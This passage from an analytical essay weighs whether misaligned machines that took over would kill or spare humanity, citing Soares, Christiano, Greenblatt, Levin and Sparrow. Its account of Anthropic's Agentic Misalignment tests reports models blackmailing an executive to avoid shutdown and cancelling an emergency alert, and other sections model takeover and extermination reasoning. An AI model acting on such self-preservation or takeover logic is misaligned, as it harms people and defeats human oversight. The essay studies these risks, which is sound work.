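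Filan also objected that people who expect AIs to become more powerful than they are could set a good example by sparing weaker animals, such as pigs, but most of these people still eat meat. Assadi replied that animals don't respect a rule against killing either, and that most people have never thought about how future AIs might judge them, whereas every AI would know that better ones were coming. But he said he might have to think about becoming a vegetarian again.

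### Weak owners in history

Conquerors have often stopped short of taking everything. Assadi told AXRP that Spain made the Aztec royal family nobles because this made Mexico easier to govern. He also retold a story in which the Mongols planned to kill the people of northern China and turn their fields into pasture, until an adviser named Yelü Chucai pointed out that they could tax the Chinese instead. These conquerors spared people who were useful to them. Their example shows why a machine might spare people while it needed them, but it is little evidence of what would happen afterwards.

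The Cherokee are a better test of law, since they did much of what Hanson would advise. In the early nineteenth century they took up the farming methods that President Jefferson's policy encouraged, signed treaties with the United States and set up a government modelled on the American one. The Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force on their land. White settlers moved in anyway, and in 1838 the army forced most of the Cherokee west under the removal policy that President Jackson had introduced, and thousands died.

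Assadi argues that removal was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because it made other tribes less willing to negotiate and so made later wars worse. He may be right about the wars, but the people who learned not to trust the United States were other Native Americans. Removal doesn't seem to have made white Americans afraid for their own farms, and their economy went on growing. The precedent applied only to Native Americans, as white Americans wanted, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect that machines could likewise limit such a precedent to humans.

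Assadi accepts that taking everything in Tasmania may have served the colonists' interests. He says the British couldn't negotiate because the Tasmanians had no rulers to negotiate with. However, in the early 1830s a colonial official, George Augustus Robinson, persuaded most of the survivors to move to an island, apparently with promises that the government didn't keep. The Tasmanians could make an agreement, but they had nobody to enforce it. Most of those who moved died on the island, although Aboriginal Tasmanians descended from people of that time are alive today.

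Weak owners did better when taking from them alarmed someone with the power to respond. In India, the British East India Company annexed several princes' states in the 1840s and 1850s, which helped provoke the rebellion of 1857. The British government then promised to respect the remaining princes' rights, and some kept their lands until 1948. When Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, much stronger countries drove it out, partly to protect their oil supplies and partly because few governments wanted conquest to become normal again.

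| Owners | What happened | Did the stronger side need them? | Who feared being next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cherokee | Lost their land | Not much | Other tribes |
| Aboriginal Tasmanians | Lost their land, and most died | No | Nobody with power |
| Indian princes after 1857 | Many kept their titles and estates | Yes, to help govern | Other princes, who could rebel |
| Countries without armies | Mostly keep their independence | Partly, for trade | Other countries, some of them strong |
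| Retired people | Keep their savings | Mostly not | Nearly everyone |

The Cherokee and the Tasmanians each lived under or beside a state that took property very seriously at home. Respect for law among the strong did little for them, because no powerful group could imagine itself in their position.

The speed of change seems to matter too. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* cites aristocrats as a class that adapted to losing influence. Many British aristocrats still own large estates. They lost power over more than a century, to people who were becoming rich themselves and wanted to keep what they had. Russian aristocrats lost their estates within months of a revolution.

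### One machine or many

None of this would help if a single machine controlled everything, since it would have no partners to alarm. Yudkowsky and Soares say that whether one machine would come to dominate is a hard question. Assadi thinks there is a 5 to 10 per cent chance that AIs improving their own software will cause explosive progress, but admits that the data behind such estimates are extremely noisy. He accepts that property rights wouldn't restrain a machine that could do everything it needed by itself. He told AXRP that, largely for this reason, the risk of extinction or something similar would be 5 to 10 per cent even if people followed his advice, and perhaps twice that if they didn't.

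Many machines may amount to only a few separate parties. Yudkowsky and Soares treat copies that work towards the same end as parts of one AI. A million copies of one model might all want the same thing, and then none would mind if another took its property. If three companies made nearly all the world's AIs, there might be only three parties to a bargain, however many computers the AIs ran on. Three parties can agree on a victim much more easily than a million can.

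Many independent machines would bring a different danger. Filan suggested that each AI might have a 0.5 per cent chance of trying to rob people, and that the first success would give the others less reason to hold back. With 1,000 such machines acting independently, the chance that at least one would try is over 99 per cent. Assadi hoped that the others would stop such attempts, to protect the whole system, but they would need to do so nearly every time.

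Barnett thinks machines would struggle to agree on people as the victims. He expects machines of many levels of intelligence, some no cleverer than people, so there would be no obvious boundary between those that produced everything and those that produced nothing. The machines might just as easily divide into workers and owners. People could also hold shares in the same companies as machines, or become part machine themselves. This would make it harder to rob people without hurting some machines, but machines could still easily tell which shareholders were human.

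If power shifted slowly, people and machines would have more time to become each other's partners, lenders and customers. Assadi expects a slow shift because AIs are already much better than people at some tasks and much worse at others, so each will need the other for a long time. But a slow shift would also give machines time to change the law. For example, they might vote for a yearly tax of 10 per cent on property, with a refund for anyone who worked. An owner who didn't work and whose property earned nothing would legally be deprived of half of it in under seven years. Obsolete machines would have reason to vote against the tax, unless it exempted them.

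Whether law protects humans therefore depends as much on who makes it as on who obeys it. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* compares intelligent machines to corporations, which care nothing for people but mostly obey the law, and predicts that machines running companies would serve human customers well, "at least for a while". It considers superintelligent governments much more hazardous because governments make their own laws. Machines that took over would be the government, so they would make the laws themselves.

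Law might also have to last a very long time by the machines' standards. A calendar year would feel like a millennium to minds that run 1,000 times as fast as human ones, and few human legal systems have protected anyone's property for that long. Filan mentioned a more distant limit, that machines might eventually run out of ways to improve. The best of them would then never become obsolete. They might still fear a strike by weaker machines, or losing their work to changing fashions, as Assadi suggested, but they would no longer have to worry that a better model would treat them as they had treated people.

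## Whether machines might care about humans a little

Usefulness, danger and law all concern what a machine would gain or lose by keeping people alive. If people were useless, harmless and outside the machines' law, their only protection would be *W*, the weight a machine gives their lives for their own sake. Premise 4 of the case for elimination is that *W* is zero, but even a very small *W* would be enough to protect them if the machine lost little enough by sparing them.

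### How cheap it would be to spare people

For a machine that meant to spread through the galaxies, the main drawback of sparing humans would probably be delay. Earth receives a tiny share of one star's output, and the machine would have billions of other stars. But it might have to build its first factories more slowly, or pause to move people into shelters. Because the universe is expanding, some galaxies would drift out of reach in the meantime. If the machine lost one part in five billion of them each year, starting a month late would deprive it of about one part in 60 billion of everything it could ever have.

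Ryan Greenblatt, who studies how to control misaligned AI, makes a similar guess in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the machines by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. That would reduce the resources they eventually reached by well under a billionth. Preserving the Earth as well would take more, though probably still less than a billionth. Storing people as computer copies of their brains might take only a trillionth.

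A machine that cared very slightly about humans could keep them alive and still destroy the planet. Greenblatt imagines one that boils the oceans and destroys the living world while keeping people in a shelter.

A billionth of the world's yearly output is roughly $100,000. One British charity for donkeys spends hundreds of times that, though most people rarely think about donkeys. If a machine cared about people as much as humanity cares about donkeys, and had no strong reason to want them dead, people would probably survive.

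### Soares and Christiano

The best-known exchange about this took place in the comments on Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). Soares argued that a machine completely indifferent to people would use the Earth as well as the Sun, burning the forests for fuel if they held more energy than it took to collect them. He also argued that it would have reason to stop people from building a rival.

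Soares recalled, without checking, that burning a square metre of living things releases about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. If so, a machine that spared the forests would lose about ten days' worth of sunlight, and would lose it only once. An indifferent machine would still take the energy, but even a slight reason to leave the forests alone could outweigh so small a gain.

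He accepted that people would be safe with a machine that enjoyed having them around more than anything it could build from the same materials. But he thought that making a machine care about them even a tiny bit, and keep caring as it grew more capable and reflected on its values, was almost as hard as aligning it completely.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped to develop training from human feedback, replied in the comments. He guessed that killing people would increase a machine's resources by something like "1 in a billion to 1 in a trillion", and argued that even a tiny preference about people would outweigh such a small gain. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend more than that on the environment, on treating fictional characters well and on respecting gods they don't believe in. He thought most minds would have messy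 preferences, and that it would be surprising if a machine had none about the civilisation that made it. He could imagine putting the chance that it would care a bit as low as 50 per cent, but not 10 per cent.

Christiano pointed out that the same argument can also give a machine reason to kill people. A machine that slightly disliked people, or slightly preferred the Earth to be one giant data centre, would have a reason to kill them that easily outweighed the effort. Because sparing people would take few resources, their fate would depend on the machine's small preferences, which could be hostile.

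Christiano still put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent. He thought complete indifference was a less likely cause than war between machines, a weak machine's struggle to win power, or some preference that conflicted with human survival. In a war, gaining a few days can help one side a great deal. If two equal rivals doubled their industry every month and one gained three days by ignoring people's safety, it would have about 7 per cent more industry than the other. That might decide the war, although taking three extra days to protect people would make almost no difference to machines as a whole.

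Soares answered that he hadn't thought much about the question, because he cared more about who would control the rest of the universe. He didn't expect long fights over resources, since he thought one machine could gain a decisive lead quickly. He found it moderately likely that a machine would care a tiny bit about something like humans, but he doubted that it would care about the people alive today.

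### What a slight concern would be for

Soares points out that people who decided to preserve nature forever might still change it deeply to suit their preferences, for example by ending the suffering of wild animals. A machine might likewise replace people with similar creatures that it preferred, which Soares counts as killing the people.

Soares gave another example in a related argument with Christiano. He might pay $5 to give all the world's fish what they want, but not if he could spend the same $5 on helping them learn the meaning of friendship, which they haven't asked for. If a machine thought about people the way Soares thinks about fish, its kindness could change them beyond recognition.

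Christiano replied that someone who tries to help a creature and finds that it hates the idea will normally try something else. People can say clearly that they don't want to die or be rebuilt, so a machine that cared about their wishes at all would know it was going against them. This seems right about the extreme cases, but it is less clear what the machine should do about wishes that change. A baby doesn't want to grow up, but few people would think it kind to keep it a baby forever, and a superintelligence might see every adult the same way. The exchange persuaded Soares to take more seriously the possibility that a misaligned machine would keep people alive and alter them.

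The two also disagreed about how often kindness arises. *Niceness is unnatural* argues that human kindness is full of detail because evolution produced it as a by-product of something else. A very different mind would fill in the details differently and would probably end up far from what people call niceness. Christiano answered that humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, and they spend much more than a millionth of their resources on weaker creatures. Nothing obvious makes human evolution unusually likely to produce kindness. AI companies also train their systems on human writing and reward them for being helpful to people, which might produce kindness at least as easily.

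One example can't show that kindness is common, but it makes it hard to be 99.9 per cent sure that a machine trained on human writing would have none. Christiano's argument needs only a very small amount. The weaker part of his case is the inference that a machine with some kindness would have the kind that keeps present-day people alive.

A machine might, for instance, care about humanity as a species but very little about individual people. Zoos have saved species with only a few dozen animals. A machine that wanted only to prevent human extinction could keep 10,000 people and let nearly eight billion die. It would then have to feed only one person for every 800,000 alive today. Those deaths would not count as elimination as defined here, because humanity would survive.

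### How a slight concern could be lost

A machine that cared slightly about humans might still spend nothing on them. A critic of Greenblatt's notes gave the example of a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents. If the two cost the same, the shopper will buy only peaches rather than spend 1 per cent of the budget on apples. Even a billionth of the reachable universe could be an entire galaxy, and a machine choosing between a galaxy and the Earth might always choose the galaxy.

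Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of concern. Even people who try to do as much good as possible would probably not kill everyone on a planet to gain another galaxy, because they think the inhabitants have a claim to be left alone. He thinks a machine could plausibly have similar preferences. He agrees that a machine that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to favour people just because they were using some of it first.

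The same critic thought a weak preference could disappear in a long plan, since each step gives the machine another chance to choose what it prefers more. If sparing people required 1,000 separate decisions and the machine had a 0.5 per cent chance of neglecting them each time, they would have less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving them all. A careful machine could avoid this by deciding once at the start, for example to build the shelters first and assign a small AI to look after them, but it would have to care enough to do so. Greenblatt notes that people and organisations hardly ever do a good job of tiny tasks that need few resources and are unrelated to their other work, so a machine might intend to spare people but never act on it.

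Impatience could have a similar effect. If a machine mostly wanted results this year, a month's delay would lose it far more than a billionth of their value. But such a machine might also be less interested in taking over, because much of what it wanted would have lost its value by the time it won.

If machines competed without being able to make agreements, even a small handicap could become serious. Suppose one group of machines doubles its resources every year, and another takes 1 per cent longer to double its own because it protects people. After a century, the second group would have about half as much as the first. It could avoid falling behind if all the machines agreed to limit how fast they grew, or if protecting people took a fixed amount of resources rather than slowing its growth. It would also have reason to delay protecting people until it was secure, but they might be dead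 by then.

A machine that cared only slightly about humans would be least likely to spare them when killing them helped it gain or keep power. If killing most people raised its chance of a successful takeover from 98 to 99 per cent, its expected gain would be a hundredth of everything it hoped to win. That is ten million times as much as it would give up if it were willing to sacrifice only a billionth of the total to spare them. A machine in this situation would spare people only if it cared about them a great deal, or if killing them would lose it useful allies and provoke more resistance.

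### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt used these considerations to make numerical estimates of what would happen if misaligned machines took over. He describes the estimates in his notes as low-effort and very speculative, and they are best read as guesses that show how his reasoning fits together.

He starts with deaths caused by the growth of machine industry. He thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance that the machines would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either from kindness or because somebody else would reward them for it. He then gives a 20 per cent chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, because of impatience, competition or neglect. The chance that the motive exists and is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.8, or roughly 70 per cent.

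There is also perhaps a 30 per cent chance that the machines would care much more, giving people over a thousandth of the weight they gave everything else. He therefore lowers the 20 per cent to about 15. Some machines might not want to expand quickly, which lowers the risk a little more. He ends up with a 25 per cent chance that industrial growth would kill a large share of people, including a 15 per cent chance that it would kill everyone.

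The result depends mostly on the 85 per cent figure. A reader who accepted the general argument put the chance that machines would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. The table keeps Greenblatt's 15 per cent chance that a motive would fail and changes only the chance that machines have one. It leaves out machines that don't want to expand quickly.

| Chance of at least a small motive | Chance that it exists and is enough | Chance that growth kills a large share of people |
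|---|---|---|
| 85% (Greenblatt) | 72% | 28% |
| 40% | 34% | 66% |
| 12% (the reader's range) | 10% | 90% |

Someone who agreed with Greenblatt about everything else could therefore expect a 90 per cent chance of catastrophe. Greenblatt became less optimistic in later discussion. He put the chance that machines would care enough about people for their own sake at about 35 per cent, and relied more on the possibility of a reward. He also raised his estimate of the chance of extinction from industrial growth to perhaps 25 per cent.

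His original notes add two other possible causes of extinction. Machines might actively want to kill people, or to change them in a way as bad as death, perhaps because training gave them odd preferences about humans. He gives this a 4 per cent chance of causing extinction. The takeover itself might also kill everyone, and he puts the chance of that at 5 per cent if industrial growth doesn't kill everyone. Together with the 15 per cent, these come to about 23 per cent, which he rounds to 25.

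In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die on average. The expected share of people killed is then

25% + 0.35 × 75% = 51%,

or about half. This is an average over very different outcomes. It doesn't mean that he expects a typical takeover to kill half of humanity.

Greenblatt counts a takeover as causing extinction if everyone dies because of it within 300 years. He counts people as dead if the machines rewire them against their will into someone very different, but not if they agree to live on as computer copies or would be content with that after thinking it over. A reader who thinks a copy of a brain is a different person would count some of his survivors as dead.

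### Levin's objection

John Clark Levin admires Greenblatt's work but expects a takeover to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. He doubts that machines would kill billions by accident while the survivors did nothing to stop them. He thinks people who learned that the oceans were about to boil would fight desperately. They might defeat the machines early, but if they didn't, the machines would exterminate them to end the threat. He also argues that hospitals, power grids and armies limit deaths in a disaster until they are overwhelmed, and then deaths can rise very quickly.

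Levin thinks that only a narrow range of abilities and intentions would lead a superintelligence to kill about half of humanity. He compares this to airliner accidents. According to him, most of them kill nobody, and roughly half of those that kill anyone kill everyone on board. Only a narrow range of speeds and angles would kill about half the passengers.

However, people aren't all in one place like passengers on an aeroplane. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europeans, and the survivors lived in the same towns and villages as the dead. Levin's argument is stronger if the machine means to kill people, because unlike a plague, it could seek out the survivors. If the deaths are a by-product of its other activities, some places may stay habitable for much longer than others.

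Levin gives a 29 per cent chance that superintelligence will leave no humans, or a tiny number in something like a zoo. He gives an 8 per cent chance that it will kill between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and the remaining 63 per cent to it killing fewer than 1 per cent. He then says that a takeover would kill about 89 per cent of people on average, but doesn't show how he got this figure.

The figure fits if takeovers happen only in his first two groups, which make up 37 per cent, and the middle group loses half its people on average. The calculation would be

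(29 + 4) / 37 = 89%.

But a machine might take over and kill hardly anyone, and such cases would fall within the 63 per cent. If they made up 13 of the 63 percentage points, the average would fall to 33/50, or 66 per cent. Greenblatt's estimate includes takeovers with few deaths, so some of the gap between 89 per cent and his 50 per cent may exist because the two figures cover different cases.

Levin also questions whether a misaligned machine would weigh its options as calmly as Greenblatt supposes. He says that when current AIs defy people, they have often taken on a confused or openly malicious character. A machine in such a state might kill people even if doing so badly harmed its own interests, so people would not be safe just because sparing them took few resources.

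### Rewards from distant civilisations

A machine that cared nothing for people might still spare them if somebody else would give it something in return. Much of Greenblatt's optimism rests on this possibility. The universe may contain other civilisations that kept control of their own machines and would want humanity to survive. If the machine met one, it might trade the people it had kept for something it wanted more. Even without meeting one, it might suspect that it was living in a simulation, run by such a civilisation to see how it treated the weak, and that kindness would be rewarded. Or it might think that distant civilisations could predict its actions and were already helping machines of the kind that spare their makers. If sparing people took a billionth of its resources, a one in a million chance of a reward worth more than a thousandth of them would be enough. In comments on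 Soares's post, Christiano took such reasons seriously, but Soares thought they were a tangent, because the machine could kill everyone, store scans of their brains and trade those instead. The other civilisations might also offer more for something else, or the machine might reject this way of reasoning. Since nobody has observed such a civilisation, the idea makes survival somewhat more likely at best, by an amount nobody can estimate.

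### What current models value

One commenter asked Soares why today's language models, which seem to care about people, weren't significant evidence against his view. He replied that a model trained to predict human writing will learn how a caring person sounds, whether or not it cares. The commenter answered that companies train these models further to give helpful answers, so the models no longer just predict text. The commenter added that the models understand ordinary human ideas much better than people who worried about AI twenty years ago might have expected. Soares granted some of this but thought that understanding what people value had never been the hard part.

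Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested what 16 models from several companies do when their goals conflict with people's interests. Each model was placed in an imaginary firm with access to its emails. In one test, the emails revealed that an executive was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent. In a more extreme test, the executive was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert that would bring help. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs.

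The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to achieve their goals, and said they knew of no such behaviour in real use. The models may also have realised that nobody was in danger. When Claude Opus 4 had to consider whether the situation was real, it used blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that it was being tested. This makes play-acting a less convincing explanation, although what a model writes about its beliefs may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

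In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving some number of lives or receiving some amount of money, and looked for a single scale of values that would explain the choices. More capable models' choices fitted such a scale better. On the scale they worked out for GPT-4o, lives in some countries counted for much more than lives in others, and the model's own well-being counted for more than that of a middle-class American.

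The method required the model to choose. Someone who thinks two lives are equally valuable, but has to pick one, may pick for a trivial reason such as the wording. Many such picks together could look like a scale of values that the person would reject. The model might also choose differently if it had to act on its answer. So the results are better evidence of a pattern in the model's answers than of what it would pursue.

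Companies have since replaced the models in both studies, but testing newer ones wouldn't remove the main difficulty. A machine would have a reason to spare people if it gave them even about a billionth of its concern, and no test of this kind could detect so little. A model that lets an executive die to protect its goal has shown that it cares more about the goal than about him, but it might still give up a billionth of its resources to save everyone. A model that rescues him every time may be following a rule from its training that it would abandon once it was powerful enough to revise its own goals, or it may behave well because it depends on people.

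The experiments are evidence against the assumption that training on human writing reliably makes a model put human life above its task. They don't settle whether a superintelligence developed from such models would care about people a little.

### What survival would be worth

If a machine spared people out of slight concern, they might live for a very long time, but only while the machine still wanted them to. Minsky supposedly said that people would be lucky to be kept as pets. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that people should not want to live this way, even under a machine that loved them.

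Sparrow relies on Philip Pettit's account of freedom. According to Pettit, one person dominates another by having the power to interfere in the other's choices at will, without having to consider the other's interests, even if the person never uses that power. A slave whose kind master lets her do whatever she likes is still a slave, because she needs his permission. Sparrow concludes that people living under a superintelligence would be unfree, however well it treated them.

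Sparrow argues that people wouldn't be free under a superintelligence even if it asked them what they wanted and did only that. He says a government's power is compatible with freedom only if citizens can stop it when its reasons fail to convince them, by overthrowing it if necessary. People couldn't overthrow a superintelligence. He also uses Pettit's test of whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. People who survived only because a machine let them would have good reason to flatter it.

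Sparrow admits that a machine that could never want to harm people would test the limits of his idea of freedom. He doubts that anyone could build one, and fears that making its goals permanent would also make any mistake in them permanent. He thinks that if people take superintelligence seriously, a concern for freedom gives them strong reason to stop research that might lead to it.

Sparrow's argument is convincing about freedom, but freedom isn't the only thing that makes life worth living. Many people have lived under rulers they couldn't question or remove, and have still loved their families, made music and been glad to be alive. Few of them would have said that death was no worse. The argument gives people a reason to avoid being ruled by machines, but once machines have taken over, being kept could still be far better than being killed.

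The comparison with pets also shows how affection can harm its recipient. People are fond of pugs and have bred them to have flat faces, which many owners find sweet but which leave many of the dogs struggling to breathe. Most owners also decide whether their pets reproduce. A machine that was slightly fond of people might breed or alter them in similar ways, as Soares feared.

A beekeeper takes honey and may replace the queen, but the bees build their own comb, find their own flowers and sometimes leave to live in a hollow tree. The beekeeper doesn't want to make them more lovable and lets them live much as wild bees do, because that is how they make honey. Bees therefore keep more of their own way of life by being useful than pugs do by being loved. People who were no longer useful to a machine couldn't expect it to leave them alone for the same reason. They would have to hope that its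 concern for them included letting them live as they chose.
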